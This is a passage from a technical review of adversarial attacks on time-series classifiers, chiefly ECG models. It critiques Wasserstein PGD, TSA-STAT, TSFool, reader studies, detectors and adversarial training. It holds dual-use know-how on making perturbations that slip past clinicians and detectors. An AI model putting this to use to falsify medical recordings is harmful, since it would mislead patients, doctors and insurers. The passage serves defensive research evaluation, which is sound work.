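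The experiments probably used a different scale from the printed formula. Under that formula, no single change can exceed the Wasserstein distance, but Wang, Xiong and Lou explain how they matched budgets with an example in which perturbations at a distance of 0.01 have a largest single change of 0.2. Dividing by the number of time steps, or rescaling the series first, would make these figures possible.

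Attacks on four kinds of neural network, tested on ECG datasets from the UCR archive, reached success rates of up to 100% on ECG5000, 62% on ECG200 and 74% on ECGFiveDays. The paper attributes the high rate on ECG5000 to its five overlapping classes, since an untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class.

Loosening either limit at first raised the attack's success rate, but on ECG200 and ECGFiveDays loosening it further lowered the rate. A looser limit only adds perturbations to choose from, so the best available attack can't get worse. The search must be failing to find it, as Wang, Xiong and Lou also conclude.

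The comparison with ordinary PGD has a similar problem. To make it fair, they gave PGD an L∞ budget equal to the largest single change in any of the Wasserstein examples, and the Wasserstein attack usually had a higher success rate. But PGD's ball then contained all of those examples. A good search of that ball would have done at least as well, so the result suggests that PGD was poorly configured or got stuck. It doesn't show that the Wasserstein ball contains better perturbations.

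The evidence that the results look more natural is a few plots, including three randomly chosen examples that compare the two attacks at the same success rate. The next section covers a study in which readers tested the Wasserstein distance.

Wang, Xiong and Lou also tried Wasserstein smoothing, a defence that adds random noise, averages the classifier's outputs and certifies that no perturbation within a radius ζ can change the averaged prediction. Certification requires that

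p ≥ exp(2√2 ζ/σ) · (1 − p)

where p is the averaged probability of the class and σ sets the noise level. With σ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.01, p must be at least 0.944. At ζ = 0.1, the chance of any other class must be below about one in two trillion, which their 100 noisy samples can't establish. They found that certified accuracy stopped falling beyond that radius, which probably reflects outputs that the computer rounded to exactly 1, and not genuine protection.

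### TSA-STAT and summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa drop point-by-point comparison altogether. Their attack, TSA-STAT, limits how far summary statistics of the series may move:

|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every statistic Sᵢ

where x′ is the altered series. For a multivariate series, the limit applies to the channel that changes most. They started with nine statistics and kept those that an optimiser could reliably hold near their original values: the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness or kurtosis. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution of values is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are.

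Belkhouja and Doppa argue against norms because the sizes of perturbations overlap with the distances between classes. In ChlorineConcentration, a dataset of water-quality readings, some series from different classes are within an L2 distance of 0.3 of each other, and the fast gradient attack with ε = 0.3 moved a series by about 0.3 on average. (Moving all 166 points by 0.3 would give an L2 norm of 3.9, so the attack must have limited the L2 norm.) In HAPT, a dataset of human movements, several Carlini-Wagner perturbations changed some value by 1.5 or more, while many pairs of series from different classes differ by less than 1.5 at every point. Belkhouja and Doppa saw similar overlaps in most of their other datasets.

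These comparisons use pairs that happen to be close, though, and say little about a series far from any other class.

Summary statistics have a more serious version of the same weakness, because all the chosen ones ignore the order of the values. Moving the pulse leaves them unchanged, and so does shuffling a heartbeat's readings, which destroys the heartbeat. Autocorrelation, which measures how values relate to earlier ones, would have detected the shuffling. It was among the nine original candidates but isn't in the final set.

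On z-normalised data the limits are weaker still, because every series has the same mean, standard deviation and root mean square. For the UCR datasets in these experiments, only skewness or kurtosis can then distinguish one series from another, so a Robusta curve and an Arabica curve with the same skewness would count as identical.

TSA-STAT builds the altered series with a polynomial:

x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

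with separate coefficients at every time step. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that polynomials reach adversarial examples that added perturbations can't. For a single series this isn't so, since the right r turns x into any series at all. The polynomial helps when one set of coefficients has to work on many series. If a₁ = 1.2 and the other coefficients are zero, a value of 0.5 rises by 0.1 and a value of −0.5 falls by 0.1, whereas a fixed perturbation would move both the same way.

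The attack minimises Carlini and Wagner's logit margin plus the total change in the statistics. The margin uses κ = 20, so the target class has to lead by 20. Changes in the statistics are penalised rather than strictly limited. The attack stops when the sum of the two terms falls below 0.1, but a lead of 20 contributes −20, so the rule as printed would accept a total change of 20 in the statistics. Belkhouja and Doppa report that the statistics did settle within their bounds in trial runs.

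TSA-STAT was tested on nine datasets in targeted attacks, which try to make the classifier predict a chosen class. On HAPT and on WISDM, a set of phone-sensor recordings, it succeeded at least 70% of the time in most settings. On ChlorineConcentration it did about as well as the fast gradient attack. Examples computed on a convolutional network also made an LSTM that the attacker had never queried predict the chosen class, at rates from 37% on HAPT to 89% on CBF, but only 5.7% on CharacterTrajectories.

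The TSA-STAT paper uses t-SNE, which places similar series near each other on a two-dimensional map, to check that the altered series stay close to the originals. On HAPT and WISDM, TSA-STAT's examples were at least as close to their originals as PGD's. A t-SNE map can't show whether a series still belongs to its true class.

### The TSA-STAT certificate

Belkhouja and Doppa also derive a certificate for each series, a number δ such that changing the series' mean by up to δ should not alter the prediction. To compute δ, their program makes thousands of noisy copies of the series, half with zero-mean noise and half with noise that has a chosen non-zero mean, and counts how often the classifier predicts each class.

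- If the most frequent class differs between the two halves, the program declines to certify.
- If every copy with the shifted noise receives the same class, δ is the chosen mean.
- Otherwise, a formula based on the two most frequent classes gives δ.

On WISDM, about 28% of the test series received a δ of 1 or more.

The formula contains an error. It depends on the Rényi divergence, which measures how different the two kinds of noise are. For Gaussian noise, the divergence should be proportional to the squared shift divided by the variance, but the paper multiplies by the variance instead. With one channel and a variance of 0.01, the error makes the permitted shift 100 times too large.

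Even with a corrected formula, the guarantee would not hold as stated, because it covers every series whose mean is within δ of the original's. All z-normalised series have a mean of 0, so a certificate for one of them, however small its δ, would mean that the classifier gives every z-normalised series the same class. This kind of argument can at most protect a noise-averaged prediction against a shift of the mean, not against an attacker who can change the series in any way that keeps its mean fixed.

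### TSFool and the camouflage coefficient

Wang, Du and colleagues keep the L2 distance but measure it from a different place. Their attack, TSFool, aims for a perturbed series that still lies among the series of its original class, even if the change itself isn't the smallest possible. The camouflage coefficient compares two relative distances:

C = (‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

Here i is the original class and j is the class that the model now predicts. The centre m is the average of all the series in a class, and d is their average distance from it. Suppose x′ is 3 units from its original class's centre, where the average distance is 2, and 6 units from the other centre, where the average is 3. Dividing each distance by its class's average gives relative distances of 1.5 and 2, and their ratio, C, is 0.75. If C is above 1, the perturbed series is relatively closer to the class the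 model predicts, and Wang, Du and colleagues regard the attack as a partial failure.

The coefficient tests class membership more directly than a norm does, because it uses the other series in both classes. But it is less reliable the worse the average represents the class. If each series in a class has a single pulse at one of six equally common positions, the class average is a flat line at one sixth of the pulse height. That flat line scores a perfect 0, even though every member of the class has a pulse and it has none.

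TSFool attacks recurrent networks. It first builds a weighted automaton, a simpler model that imitates the network but groups inputs by their raw values. It then looks for test series that the automaton classifies correctly and the network gets wrong. For each of these, it finds the nearest series of the same class that the network gets right, and moves this series towards the misclassified one in ever smaller steps until the network's prediction is about to change. Adding a little random noise then changes the prediction.

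A series between two endpoints of the same class should usually belong to that class too, but this can fail when the endpoints differ in timing. For example, the series halfway between one with a pulse at the second step and one with a pulse at the fifth has two pulses of half the height.

The experiments tested TSFool and nine other attacks on LSTMs, using ten UCR datasets. The table shows the published averages for TSFool and three of the others. The perturbation ratio is the size of the change relative to the range of values in the dataset. Boundary Attack is a slow black-box method that searches along the decision boundary.

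| Attack | Success rate | Perturbation ratio | Camouflage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSFool | 87.8% | 4.6% | 0.81 |
| PGD | 76.8% | 22.7% | 0.99 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 69.9% | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.0% | 3.0% | 0.88 |

TSFool's lead on the coefficient depends on the averaging method. The published averages leave out each attack's highest and lowest coefficients. For TSFool, this removes a 1.60 on DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup, a dataset of finger-bone outlines. TSFool's coefficient on another bone dataset was 1.13, so by the paper's standard the attack partly failed on two of the ten datasets. A plain average over all ten gives 0.875 for TSFool and 0.865 for Boundary Attack.

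The success rates also need to be compared with care. On each of the six two-class datasets, at least one rival attack has a success rate exactly equal to the network's accuracy before the attack. On ECG200, three of them score 74%, and the network originally classified 74 of the 100 test series correctly. If success means that the network gets the true class wrong, an attack that changes every prediction would score 74%, because it would also correct the 26 wrong predictions. TSFool avoids this limit because it starts only from series that the network classifies correctly. When Wang, Du and colleagues ran the other attacks on the same starting series, the best of them reached 84.3%, which is closer to TSFool's rate but still below it.

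DTW provides some independent evidence that TSFool keeps perturbed series close to the originals. On ECG200, the average DTW distance between original and perturbed series was 0.64 for TSFool and 1.17 for PGD.

An extended version attacks every test series instead of only a convenient subset. It succeeded 83.9% of the time and improved the average coefficient to 0.78, but the perturbation ratio rose from 4.6% to 10.7%. The perturbed series were therefore closer to the centre of their original class but much further from the original series. A cardiologist who compares the trace with the patient's earlier recordings could notice that difference even if the coefficient is low.

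## Whether people notice the change and the true class survives

In three studies, researchers showed people heartbeat traces altered by adversarial attacks. Chen and colleagues asked lay people which of two altered traces was closer to the original. Han and colleagues asked two clinicians to pick the altered trace out of a pair. Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, asked six medical professionals whether single heartbeats were natural or computer-generated. Only the last two questions test whether people notice a change, because a person can say which of two altered traces is closer to the original even when both look obviously fake.

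### Lay viewers compare smoothness with L2

Chen and colleagues recruited 57 people without medical training on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each trial, a participant saw an original ECG with two altered versions and chose the one that looked closer to the original. The attacks minimised the squared L2 norm, the smoothness measure (which penalises uneven changes from one point to the next) or a combination of the two. The study used 600 altered ECGs from each attack, 50 for each pair of starting and target class. Five people judged each comparison, giving 9,000 judgements.

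| Comparison | First wins with 4 or 5 votes | First wins with 3 votes | Second wins with 3 votes | Second wins with 4 or 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness against L2 | 58.7% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Combined against L2 | 65.5% | 18.5% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Smoothness against combined | 31.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 15.8% |

Smoothness therefore beat L2 in 81% of the comparisons. Each comparison was decided by majority vote, which exaggerates the preference. The table implies that smoothness received between 64% and 78% of the individual votes. Smoothness also beat the combined measure, 60% to 40%, but with only between 52% and 61% of the individual votes.

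The preference over L2 is still clear, and it may be stronger than reported. Chen and colleagues describe no checks for inattentive participants, who would vote more or less at random and pull the results towards 50%. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the attacks used the same settings rather than perturbations of the same size. It is also odd that the combined measure beat the ordinary L2 attack in 84% of comparisons, since its formula, as printed, is almost entirely a weak L2 penalty. The program probably weighted the two terms differently.

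Chen and colleagues left out a fourth attack, based on Soft-DTW, a differentiable version of dynamic time warping (DTW). Each step took about 12 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the other attacks, and each example needed hundreds of steps. The omission is unfortunate because they cite earlier studies in which DTW-type measures matched people's similarity rankings of curves better than Euclidean distance did.

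### Clinicians pick out the altered trace

Han and colleagues asked a board-certified medicine specialist and a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology, the study of the heart's rhythm, to tell altered ECGs from originals. Each clinician saw 100 pairs containing an original ECG and a version altered by ordinary PGD, then 100 pairs altered by the smoothed attack instead. The clinicians identified the altered trace in 95% of the PGD pairs and 62% of the smoothed pairs.

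Guessing would give 50%, so smoothing removed most of the clinicians' advantage over chance. If they saw the change in some pairs and guessed in the rest, a score of 62% means they saw it in 24% of pairs, since 24% plus half of the remaining 76% is 62%. The same calculation for PGD means they saw the change in 90% of pairs.

The electrophysiologist scored 65% on the smoothed pairs and the other clinician 59%. Someone guessing on 100 pairs would get 65 or more right about once in 570 attempts, and 59 or more about once in 23. So the electrophysiologist could almost certainly see some difference, but the evidence that the other clinician could is weak.

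This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the published version, reproduced on the website of the health-data company Evidation, in which Han and colleagues call their examples "invisible to human expert evaluation". Their own numbers support the narrower claim that the smoothed examples are much harder to spot than those made by PGD.

The study also had only two readers, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general. Both saw the original and altered traces side by side and knew that one had been altered. A doctor reading a new recording has neither advantage and might miss changes that these two caught. An insurer who suspects fraud and has the patient's earlier ECGs would be in a somewhat similar position to the two readers, although an earlier ECG never exactly matches the unaltered version of the new one.

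### Six readers and 219 heartbeats

Wessell wrote an undergraduate thesis at Emory University under Li Xiong, a co-author of the Wasserstein PGD attack, hoping to learn which distance best matches human perception. The attacks followed Carlini and Wagner's design and used the L2, L∞, or Wasserstein distance, or a mixture of L2 and Wasserstein in which α is the weight on Wasserstein.

Six medical professionals from Emory University Hospital, all experienced in reading ECGs, viewed each heartbeat plotted as a plain black line and marked it as natural or computer-generated. The heartbeats came from two UCR datasets, ECG200 and ECG5000. Wessell set each attack's constant so that the attack fooled the network 90% to 95% of the time, or 70% for one network that was harder to attack.

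| Distance | Heartbeats shown | Marked natural |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 30 | 40.0% |
| Mixed, α = 0.1 | 30 | 42.2% |
| L∞ | 29 | 43.1% |
| Mixed, α = 0.75 | 30 | 43.3% |
| Mixed, α = 0.25 | 29 | 44.3% |
| Mixed, α = 0.9 | 30 | 45.0% |
| Wasserstein | 28 | 45.8% |
| None (natural) | 13 | 51.3% |

These add up to 219 heartbeats, although the methods chapter gives 218. With six readers, each row for an attack contains 168 to 180 judgements, and the row for natural heartbeats contains only 78.

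The Wasserstein attack ranks best, but none of the differences between attacks is statistically significant. Wessell reports a "confidence level" of 0.2 that L2 and Wasserstein differ, and 0.29 for L2 against the mixture with α = 0.9. A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives p-values of 0.19 and 0.29, so the reported numbers are probably p-values. The evidence would then be stronger than the thesis suggests, though the p-values are still far above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true rates were 40.0% and 45.8%, a study would need about 1,100 judgements per attack for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

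More judgements of the same kind might not have helped, because the readers seem to have been guessing. They marked natural heartbeats as natural only 51% of the time, and they didn't agree on which heartbeats looked artificial. If six people each mark a heartbeat as natural with a probability of 43%, regardless of what it looks like, the share of "natural" answers will vary between heartbeats with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The published standard deviations run from 0.14 to 0.23, so no group of heartbeats shows clear signs of including both some that most readers accepted and some that most rejected.

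One of the readers later offered the explanation that physicians rarely look at just one heartbeat, since an ordinary ECG covers many. Wessell therefore recommends longer recordings for future work, and also suggests showing readers the original and asking how much manipulation the altered version needed. That comparison would make guessing less of a problem, but it would measure similarity, as Chen and colleagues did, rather than whether a trace looks suspicious on its own.

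The two kinds of judgement can differ. On ECG200, the Wasserstein examples had larger DTW distances from their originals than the L2 examples did, on all three networks in the reader study. The readers could not notice this because they never saw the originals.

### How SCOOTER would test the claims

A result like Wessell's, in which readers couldn't tell altered heartbeats from natural ones, doesn't show that the alterations are imperceptible. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) explain why in *SCOOTER*, a set of guidelines and software for testing attacks on images. A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small or too noisy to detect a difference. To support a claim of imperceptibility, researchers have to show that any difference is smaller than a margin they set in advance.

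In SCOOTER, participants rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Let Δ be the mean rating of the real images minus that of the altered ones. The margin is 0.2, so the attack passes if the data support

−0.2 < Δ < 0.2

The researchers run one test against Δ being below −0.2 and another against it being above 0.2, and both must be significant. They calculate Δ with a statistical model that accounts for different people rating different images.

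Wessell's data would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, chosen here for illustration. The readers marked 43.4% of all the altered heartbeats as natural, against 51.3% of the natural ones, a gap of 7.9 points. Assuming the judgements were independent, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −1.7 to 17.5 points, which extends beyond the margin. The interval also includes zero, so the study doesn't show that the readers noticed the changes. If there were no true gap, about 430 judgements each of altered and natural heartbeats would give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 10 points.

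Experts' answers on the smoothed examples of Han and colleagues already differ from what guessing would produce, so a larger study would be more likely to confirm that experts can see the change than to show that they can't.

| Feature | Chen and colleagues, lay viewers | Han and colleagues, pairs | Wessell | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 2 | 6 | 50 per attack |
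| Unaltered examples | shown for reference | one in each pair | 13 of 219 | 50 of 100 |
| Answer | closer of two | altered one of two | natural or generated | five-point scale |
| Screening and attention checks | none described | none described | none described | yes |
| Equivalence test | no | no | no | yes |

In SCOOTER's first experiment, Fazlija and colleagues recruited 128 participants and kept 74. Of the others, 17 failed a test for colour-blindness, 16 failed a comprehension test that required spotting the modified image in at least five of six pairs, and 5 failed the attention checks. The rest had technical problems or never started. The comprehension test would have been especially useful for Wessell, because it might have revealed before the main study that the readers couldn't judge single heartbeats.

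Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on 346 people in total, and participants noticed the changes made by all six. For the three attacks that recolour images, real images had a mean rating of about 0.9 to 1.0 and altered ones of −1.1 to −1.7. These gaps are at least ten times the margin. The attacks had no norm limit, so the result doesn't imply that people would notice a small bounded perturbation of a time series. But several of the attacks were designed to look natural, which is a reason to be cautious about untested claims of imperceptibility.

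In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues recommend 50 participants because the mean ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.04 when they repeatedly drew groups of 50 from their data. Each draw took 50 people from a pool of 61 or 74, so the groups overlapped heavily. Assuming no draw included the same person twice, separate groups of 50 would vary more, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for real images. The margin of 0.2 is also based on the fluctuations in these draws, not on a study of how large a difference matters in practice.

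Researchers also can't easily copy the design for ECGs. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that one study costs about £215, because anyone with normal colour vision and fluent English can take part. Fifty cardiologists would cost much more and be harder to find. A few specialists could each judge hundreds of traces to show whether they notice a change, but generalising to the profession would require more specialists. The full design is affordable for series that lay people can judge, such as handwriting.

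### Claims that rest on the authors' own inspection

Many claims about stealth haven't been tested with human viewers. Pialla and colleagues plotted attacks on one series from the Beef dataset and judged that only the perturbation from SGM, their smoothed attack, would go unnoticed. They fairly chose a series on which every attack had succeeded, but they knew which curve was which. Their general conclusion that smoothing makes attacks harder to see is based on such examples.

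Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, also judged the altered signals by eye themselves. They attacked a heart-rhythm classifier by querying it thousands of times, without access to its gradients, and found the closest altered ECGs in each batch "practically indistinguishable" from the originals. With a limit of 15,000 queries, the smallest L2 distance among 92 examples was 1.7 and the median was 19.7. They thought a viewer would probably not notice the noise in a median example without seeing the original alongside it. They leave evaluation by a panel of cardiologists to future work.

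Karim and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Wang, Xiong and Lou also make claims about visibility without running a reader study. Wessell's study comes closest to testing the claim that Wasserstein examples look more natural, but it was inconclusive.

Distance measures are a poor replacement for tests with people. SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a news summary from a computer-security network, describes a University of the Basque Country study of attacks on speech recognition. The researchers asked 36 people to evaluate altered recordings and concluded that the usual distortion measures don't reliably reflect what listeners perceive. Audio recordings are also time series, though people hear them rather than viewing them as a line, as they do with an ECG.

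### Diagnoses that stayed the same

An altered ECG can look suspicious and still show the same disease. To check whether the alterations changed the diagnosis, Chen and colleagues took 12 recordings, six with a normal rhythm, three with atrial fibrillation and three with another abnormal rhythm. They made three altered versions of each, one for each measure of closeness, and shuffled all 48 ECGs. Three cardiologists then sorted them into the dataset's four classes.

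All three cardiologists gave every altered ECG the same class as its original, for a total of 108 consistent judgements. The only disagreement with the dataset came when one cardiologist labelled an unaltered recording of atrial fibrillation as another abnormal rhythm. The perturbations mostly fell in the valleys between heartbeats, whereas the cardiologists relied on the intervals between peaks.

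The cardiologists noticed subtle changes that they thought might be instrument noise, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacks aroused no suspicion. They also weren't asked to look for tampering. The L2 attack, which produced unnatural small peaks, passed as easily as the smoother attacks. A conspicuous change can therefore leave the diagnosis intact, so testing the diagnosis doesn't show whether an attack is stealthy.

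The sample was also small. If the 12 recordings are the independent units, the true rate of changed diagnoses could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, even though none changed in the study. Each cardiologist also saw four versions of every recording, and might have recognised a trace and repeated the earlier answer.

Han and colleagues used more recordings but asked an easier question. They showed two clinicians 250 pairs, each an original recording and its smoothed adversarial version, and asked whether both belonged to the same class. On average, the clinicians said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. In one passage, Han and colleagues mistakenly give 98.6% as the share of altered signals that the network misdiagnosed. The attack changed the network's diagnosis in 74% of cases.

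Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) presented the remaining 1.4% as evidence that clinicians are harder to fool than the network. That is a fair reading, but showing two nearly identical traces side by side encourages the answer "same class". Han and colleagues describe no pairs from different classes, which would have shown whether the clinicians were looking closely. Labeling the traces separately, in shuffled order, as in Chen and colleagues' study, would be a stricter test.

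### A nearest-neighbour classifier as judge

For most time-series datasets, no panel of experts could judge whether a perturbed series keeps its true class. Pialla and colleagues therefore used a second classifier, one-nearest-neighbour with DTW, to check. If it assigns the original and perturbed series to the same class, they take this as a sign that the true class has survived.

Pialla and colleagues ran the test on a subset of the UCR archive. The paper gives the number of datasets as 22 in one place and 23 in another, but names only 21. On 18 of these, including Car, Wine, Yoga and FordB, the judge gave most series the same class before and after the attack. On the other three, EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian, the judge put all the perturbed series into a single class, and the researchers conclude that the true classes changed. Overall, they report no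 change on 19 of 23 datasets.

If "most" is the criterion, a dataset counts as unchanged even when the judge switches class on 40% of its series. A more serious problem is that the judge can be wrong. Suppose it classifies 70 of 100 originals correctly and gives 90 of the perturbed series the same class as before. Up to 30 of those 90 could be series it misclassified both times, which provide no evidence about whether the true class survived. A judge that always returned the same class would pass every attack.

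When the judge's prediction changes, either the series now belongs to another class or the attack has made the judge misclassify it too. Pialla and colleagues' test counts this as a change of true class, but Karim and colleagues attacked the same kind of nearest-neighbour classifier and counted each correct prediction that became wrong as a success. The test is formally a transfer experiment, and its outcome doesn't show which explanation is right. If the judge were reliable enough to correct the network, there would be little reason to use the network.

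The judge is also closely related to the distance limits it is supposed to check. Suppose it uses Euclidean distance, and the nearest stored series of the same class is 4 away while the nearest of any other class is 6 away. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.9 can increase the first distance to at most 4.9 and reduce the second to no less than 5.1, so the judge's answer can't change. DTW gives no exact guarantee, but small perturbations will usually leave its nearest neighbour in the same class too. An unchanged answer therefore mostly shows that the perturbation was small compared with the gaps between stored series. That is useful because a fixed budget doesn't take those gaps into account, but the judge would still miss a small change that crosses a fine distinction between classes.

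In each of the three datasets where the classes appeared to change, the perturbed series collapsed into a single class, which looks more like a fault in the comparison than an effect of the attack. Real changes would be expected to spread the series over several classes, at least in EOGVerticalSignal and MelbournePedestrian, which have twelve and ten. All three datasets joined the archive in 2018, when the curators stopped normalising new data where they could, while 17 of the 18 unchanged datasets come from the 2015 edition. If the program normalised the series before the attack but the judge compared them with unnormalised examples, every perturbed series would be matched to whichever stored series was nearest to zero. This conjecture is easy to check. If the judge also puts the normalised series into one class when they have no perturbation, the attack isn't the cause.

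Pialla and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations may change a series' true class, and that this problem remains unsolved. Simulated datasets offer one way around it. When a known rule generates each class, a researcher can at least calculate how probable the perturbed series is under each rule, without relying on a classifier that makes its own errors.

### Digits written in the air

In some datasets, almost anyone can name the class. RTD, for example, contains about 20,000 recordings of people writing the digits 0 to 9 in the air. Each recording is a trajectory, a list of the positions the writer passed through, in order, and drawing them as a line shows the digit.

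Pialla and colleagues attacked this dataset with SGM and changed the predicted digit for 82.9% of the series. They plotted some originals with their perturbed versions and saw no difference. This is stronger evidence than the nearest-neighbour test because readers can check the plots themselves, and a series that still looks like the same digit has kept its true class.

Smooth perturbations also suit this kind of data. Adding the same amount to every horizontal position moves the digit sideways without changing its shape, and a slow drift slants or stretches it slightly. A sawtooth of the same size would make the line shaky, although people could probably still read the digit. Air-writing may therefore be one of the easier cases for an attacker who has to preserve the class, so the result may not hold for coffee spectrographs or heartbeats.

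The 82.9% is the share of series whose predicted class changed. Pialla and colleagues don't report how many of the perturbed digits people could still read correctly, so the only evidence that the digits stayed readable is their own inspection of a few plots. Even under the fairly pessimistic assumption that a tenth of all the perturbed digits became unreadable or turned into other digits, at least 72.9% of the series would still have a changed prediction and be readable as the original digit.

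Lay people could cheaply settle whether perturbed handwritten digits keep their true class by reading them in random order, mixed with unaltered digits to show how often they misread ordinary handwriting. If they read 300 perturbed digits, each from a different recording, without a mistake, the true misreading rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence.

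## Machine detectors and adversarial training

People have judged only a few kinds of series by eye, but a program can inspect any series. An operator can put a detector in front of the classifier and reject whatever it flags, so an attacker may have to fool both models. Pialla and colleagues built such a detector to compare their attacks. They split each dataset's series into 80% for training and 20% for testing, added a perturbed copy of every series, and trained a small convolutional network to tell the originals from the copies.

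| Attack | Detector accuracy | Flags on perturbed series minus flags on originals |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 61.99% | 24 points |
| Gradient Method, clipped | 56.97% | 14 points |
| Gradient Method | 56.50% | 13 points |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.70% | 11 points |
| SGM | 54.53% | 9 points |

Half the test series are originals, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last column, which is twice the accuracy minus 100, shows that this filter would be of little use. For example, if it caught 60% of the BIM series, it would also reject 36% of the originals.

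Pialla and colleagues conclude that smooth perturbations are better at fooling both deep classifiers and people. The detection ranking only partly supports this, because the clipped Gradient Method was the second smoothest of the five attacks by their measure but the second easiest to detect. SGM's perturbations were also smaller than BIM's on most datasets, so size could explain some of the difference in detection between those two.

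The accuracies depend on the detector as much as on the attacks, and Pialla and colleagues concede that a deeper model could have done better. Many of the datasets also provided little training data. Coffee has only 56 series, so the detector had at most 45 originals and their copies to train on. Kim and colleagues used a detector that was far more accurate against BIM at the same ε, although on fewer datasets and different classifiers. An accuracy near 50% would be good evidence of stealth if the same detector easily caught other attacks on the same data. The best accuracy of Pialla and colleagues' detector was 62%, so their results support the claim that SGM is harder to detect than BIM, but not that it is hard to detect.

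### Detectors that learn from clean series

A defender seldom has examples of the attack to train on. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, designed a detector that needs none:

1. Draw a recurrence plot, a square image whose pixel in row t and column u is |xₜ − xᵤ|.
2. Make two altered versions of the image, using operations that suppress or exaggerate small spots.
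3. Normalise the brightness and contrast of each image locally and summarise its pixels with two numbers, which gives six numbers for the three images.
4. Learn the region that these six numbers occupy for clean series, and flag any series outside it.

An attack leaves small specks in the plot, and the operations in step 2 affect a speckled image differently from a clean one. The detector should work best on jagged perturbations. Adding a constant to every value in the series does not change the plot, because the constant cancels in each difference. A slow wave changes neighbouring pixels by almost the same amount, and the local normalisation largely removes this shared change. A sawtooth of ±0.1 changes some differences by 0.2 but does not change the pixels next to them.

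The tests used FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum, all of which tend to produce jagged changes. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar left the Carlini-Wagner attack and attackers who know about the detector to future work. They report ranks rather than accuracies, and their detector ranked ahead of random guessing and of a 2020 detector that had failed to produce usable features on 13 of the 85 datasets. The 97% accuracy associated with this approach is the 2020 detector's best result, not its average.

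They also added random noise to clean series, at the same strength as the attacks. On the two datasets they plotted, the noisy series formed a group separate from both the clean and the attacked ones. The detector may still raise false alarms on noisy series, however, because it flags anything outside the clean region.

*ReLATE+* also trains its detection stage on clean series. It combines a wavelet detector with a Fourier transform that checks the whole series for unusual frequencies. Each method flags a share of the series in a dataset, and the program uses the higher share. It classes the dataset as clean if that share is below 13%, partly attacked if it is between 13% and 87%, and fully attacked if it is above 87%.

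| Detector | Learns from | Tested on | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pialla and colleagues | clean and perturbed series | UCR archive, five attacks | one series | 54.5% to 62.0% accuracy |
| Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar | clean series | 85 UCR datasets, four attacks | one series | ranks only |
| *ReLATE+* | clean series | 6 UEA datasets, seven attacks | a whole dataset | 40 of 42 attacked and 5 of 6 clean datasets correct |

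The high score for *ReLATE+* is for classifying whole datasets, so it can't be compared with accuracy on single series. If its detector flagged every attacked series and 7% of clean ones, a dataset with one attacked series in twenty would have about 12% of its series flagged and be classed as clean. That result would not help an insurer determine whether a single ECG had been altered. The threshold also leaves little margin for error, since the detector flagged 12.2% of the series on two clean datasets.

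Both missed attacks used DeepFool, which makes small perturbations. The detector flagged 54% of the DeepFool series on the Cricket dataset. On NATOPS it flagged 15.6% according to the results table, but about half according to the text. The misclassified clean dataset was BasicMotions. The Fourier method flagged every clean series in that dataset but none of the attacked series under five of the seven attacks, so it had evidently learned some feature of the dataset other than signs of an attack.

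False alarms matter more in use than in these tests, because real attacks are presumably rare. If one series in a thousand has been attacked and a detector catches 95% of attacks but flags 10% of clean series, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be real attacks. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) trains perturbations against a detector as well as a classifier. A detection rate measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector is therefore likely to be higher than the rate in use.

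### Training on the worst series in the ball

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each series x, whereas adversarial training lowers it on the most damaging series within the budget. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, write the objective as

minimise over θ the average of [ max loss(x + r) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε ]

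where θ stands for the network's weights and the average runs over the training series. PGD searches for the maximum inside the brackets. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the series PGD found, keeping the original class as the correct answer. Each adjustment moves the decision boundary, so PGD has to search again for the next batch.

The norm in this formula determines what the network learns to resist. Take two linear classifiers that both give a four-point series a score of 0.40. One has a weight of 2 on a single point and zero elsewhere, and the other has a weight of 0.8 on every point. The smallest perturbations that reach the boundary are:

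| Classifier | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Four weights of 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Only the first classifier resists every attack within an L∞ budget of 0.15, and only the second does so within an L2 budget of 0.22. Training against perturbations bounded in one norm can therefore favour a classifier that is weaker against those bounded in the other. Neither kind of training establishes how a classifier will handle a pulse that arrives one step late.

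The budget matters in the same way. Fink and colleagues measured the robustness of CERN's collimator classifier, trained it further on PGD examples, and attacked it again.

| Perturbation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 93.9% | 94.3% |
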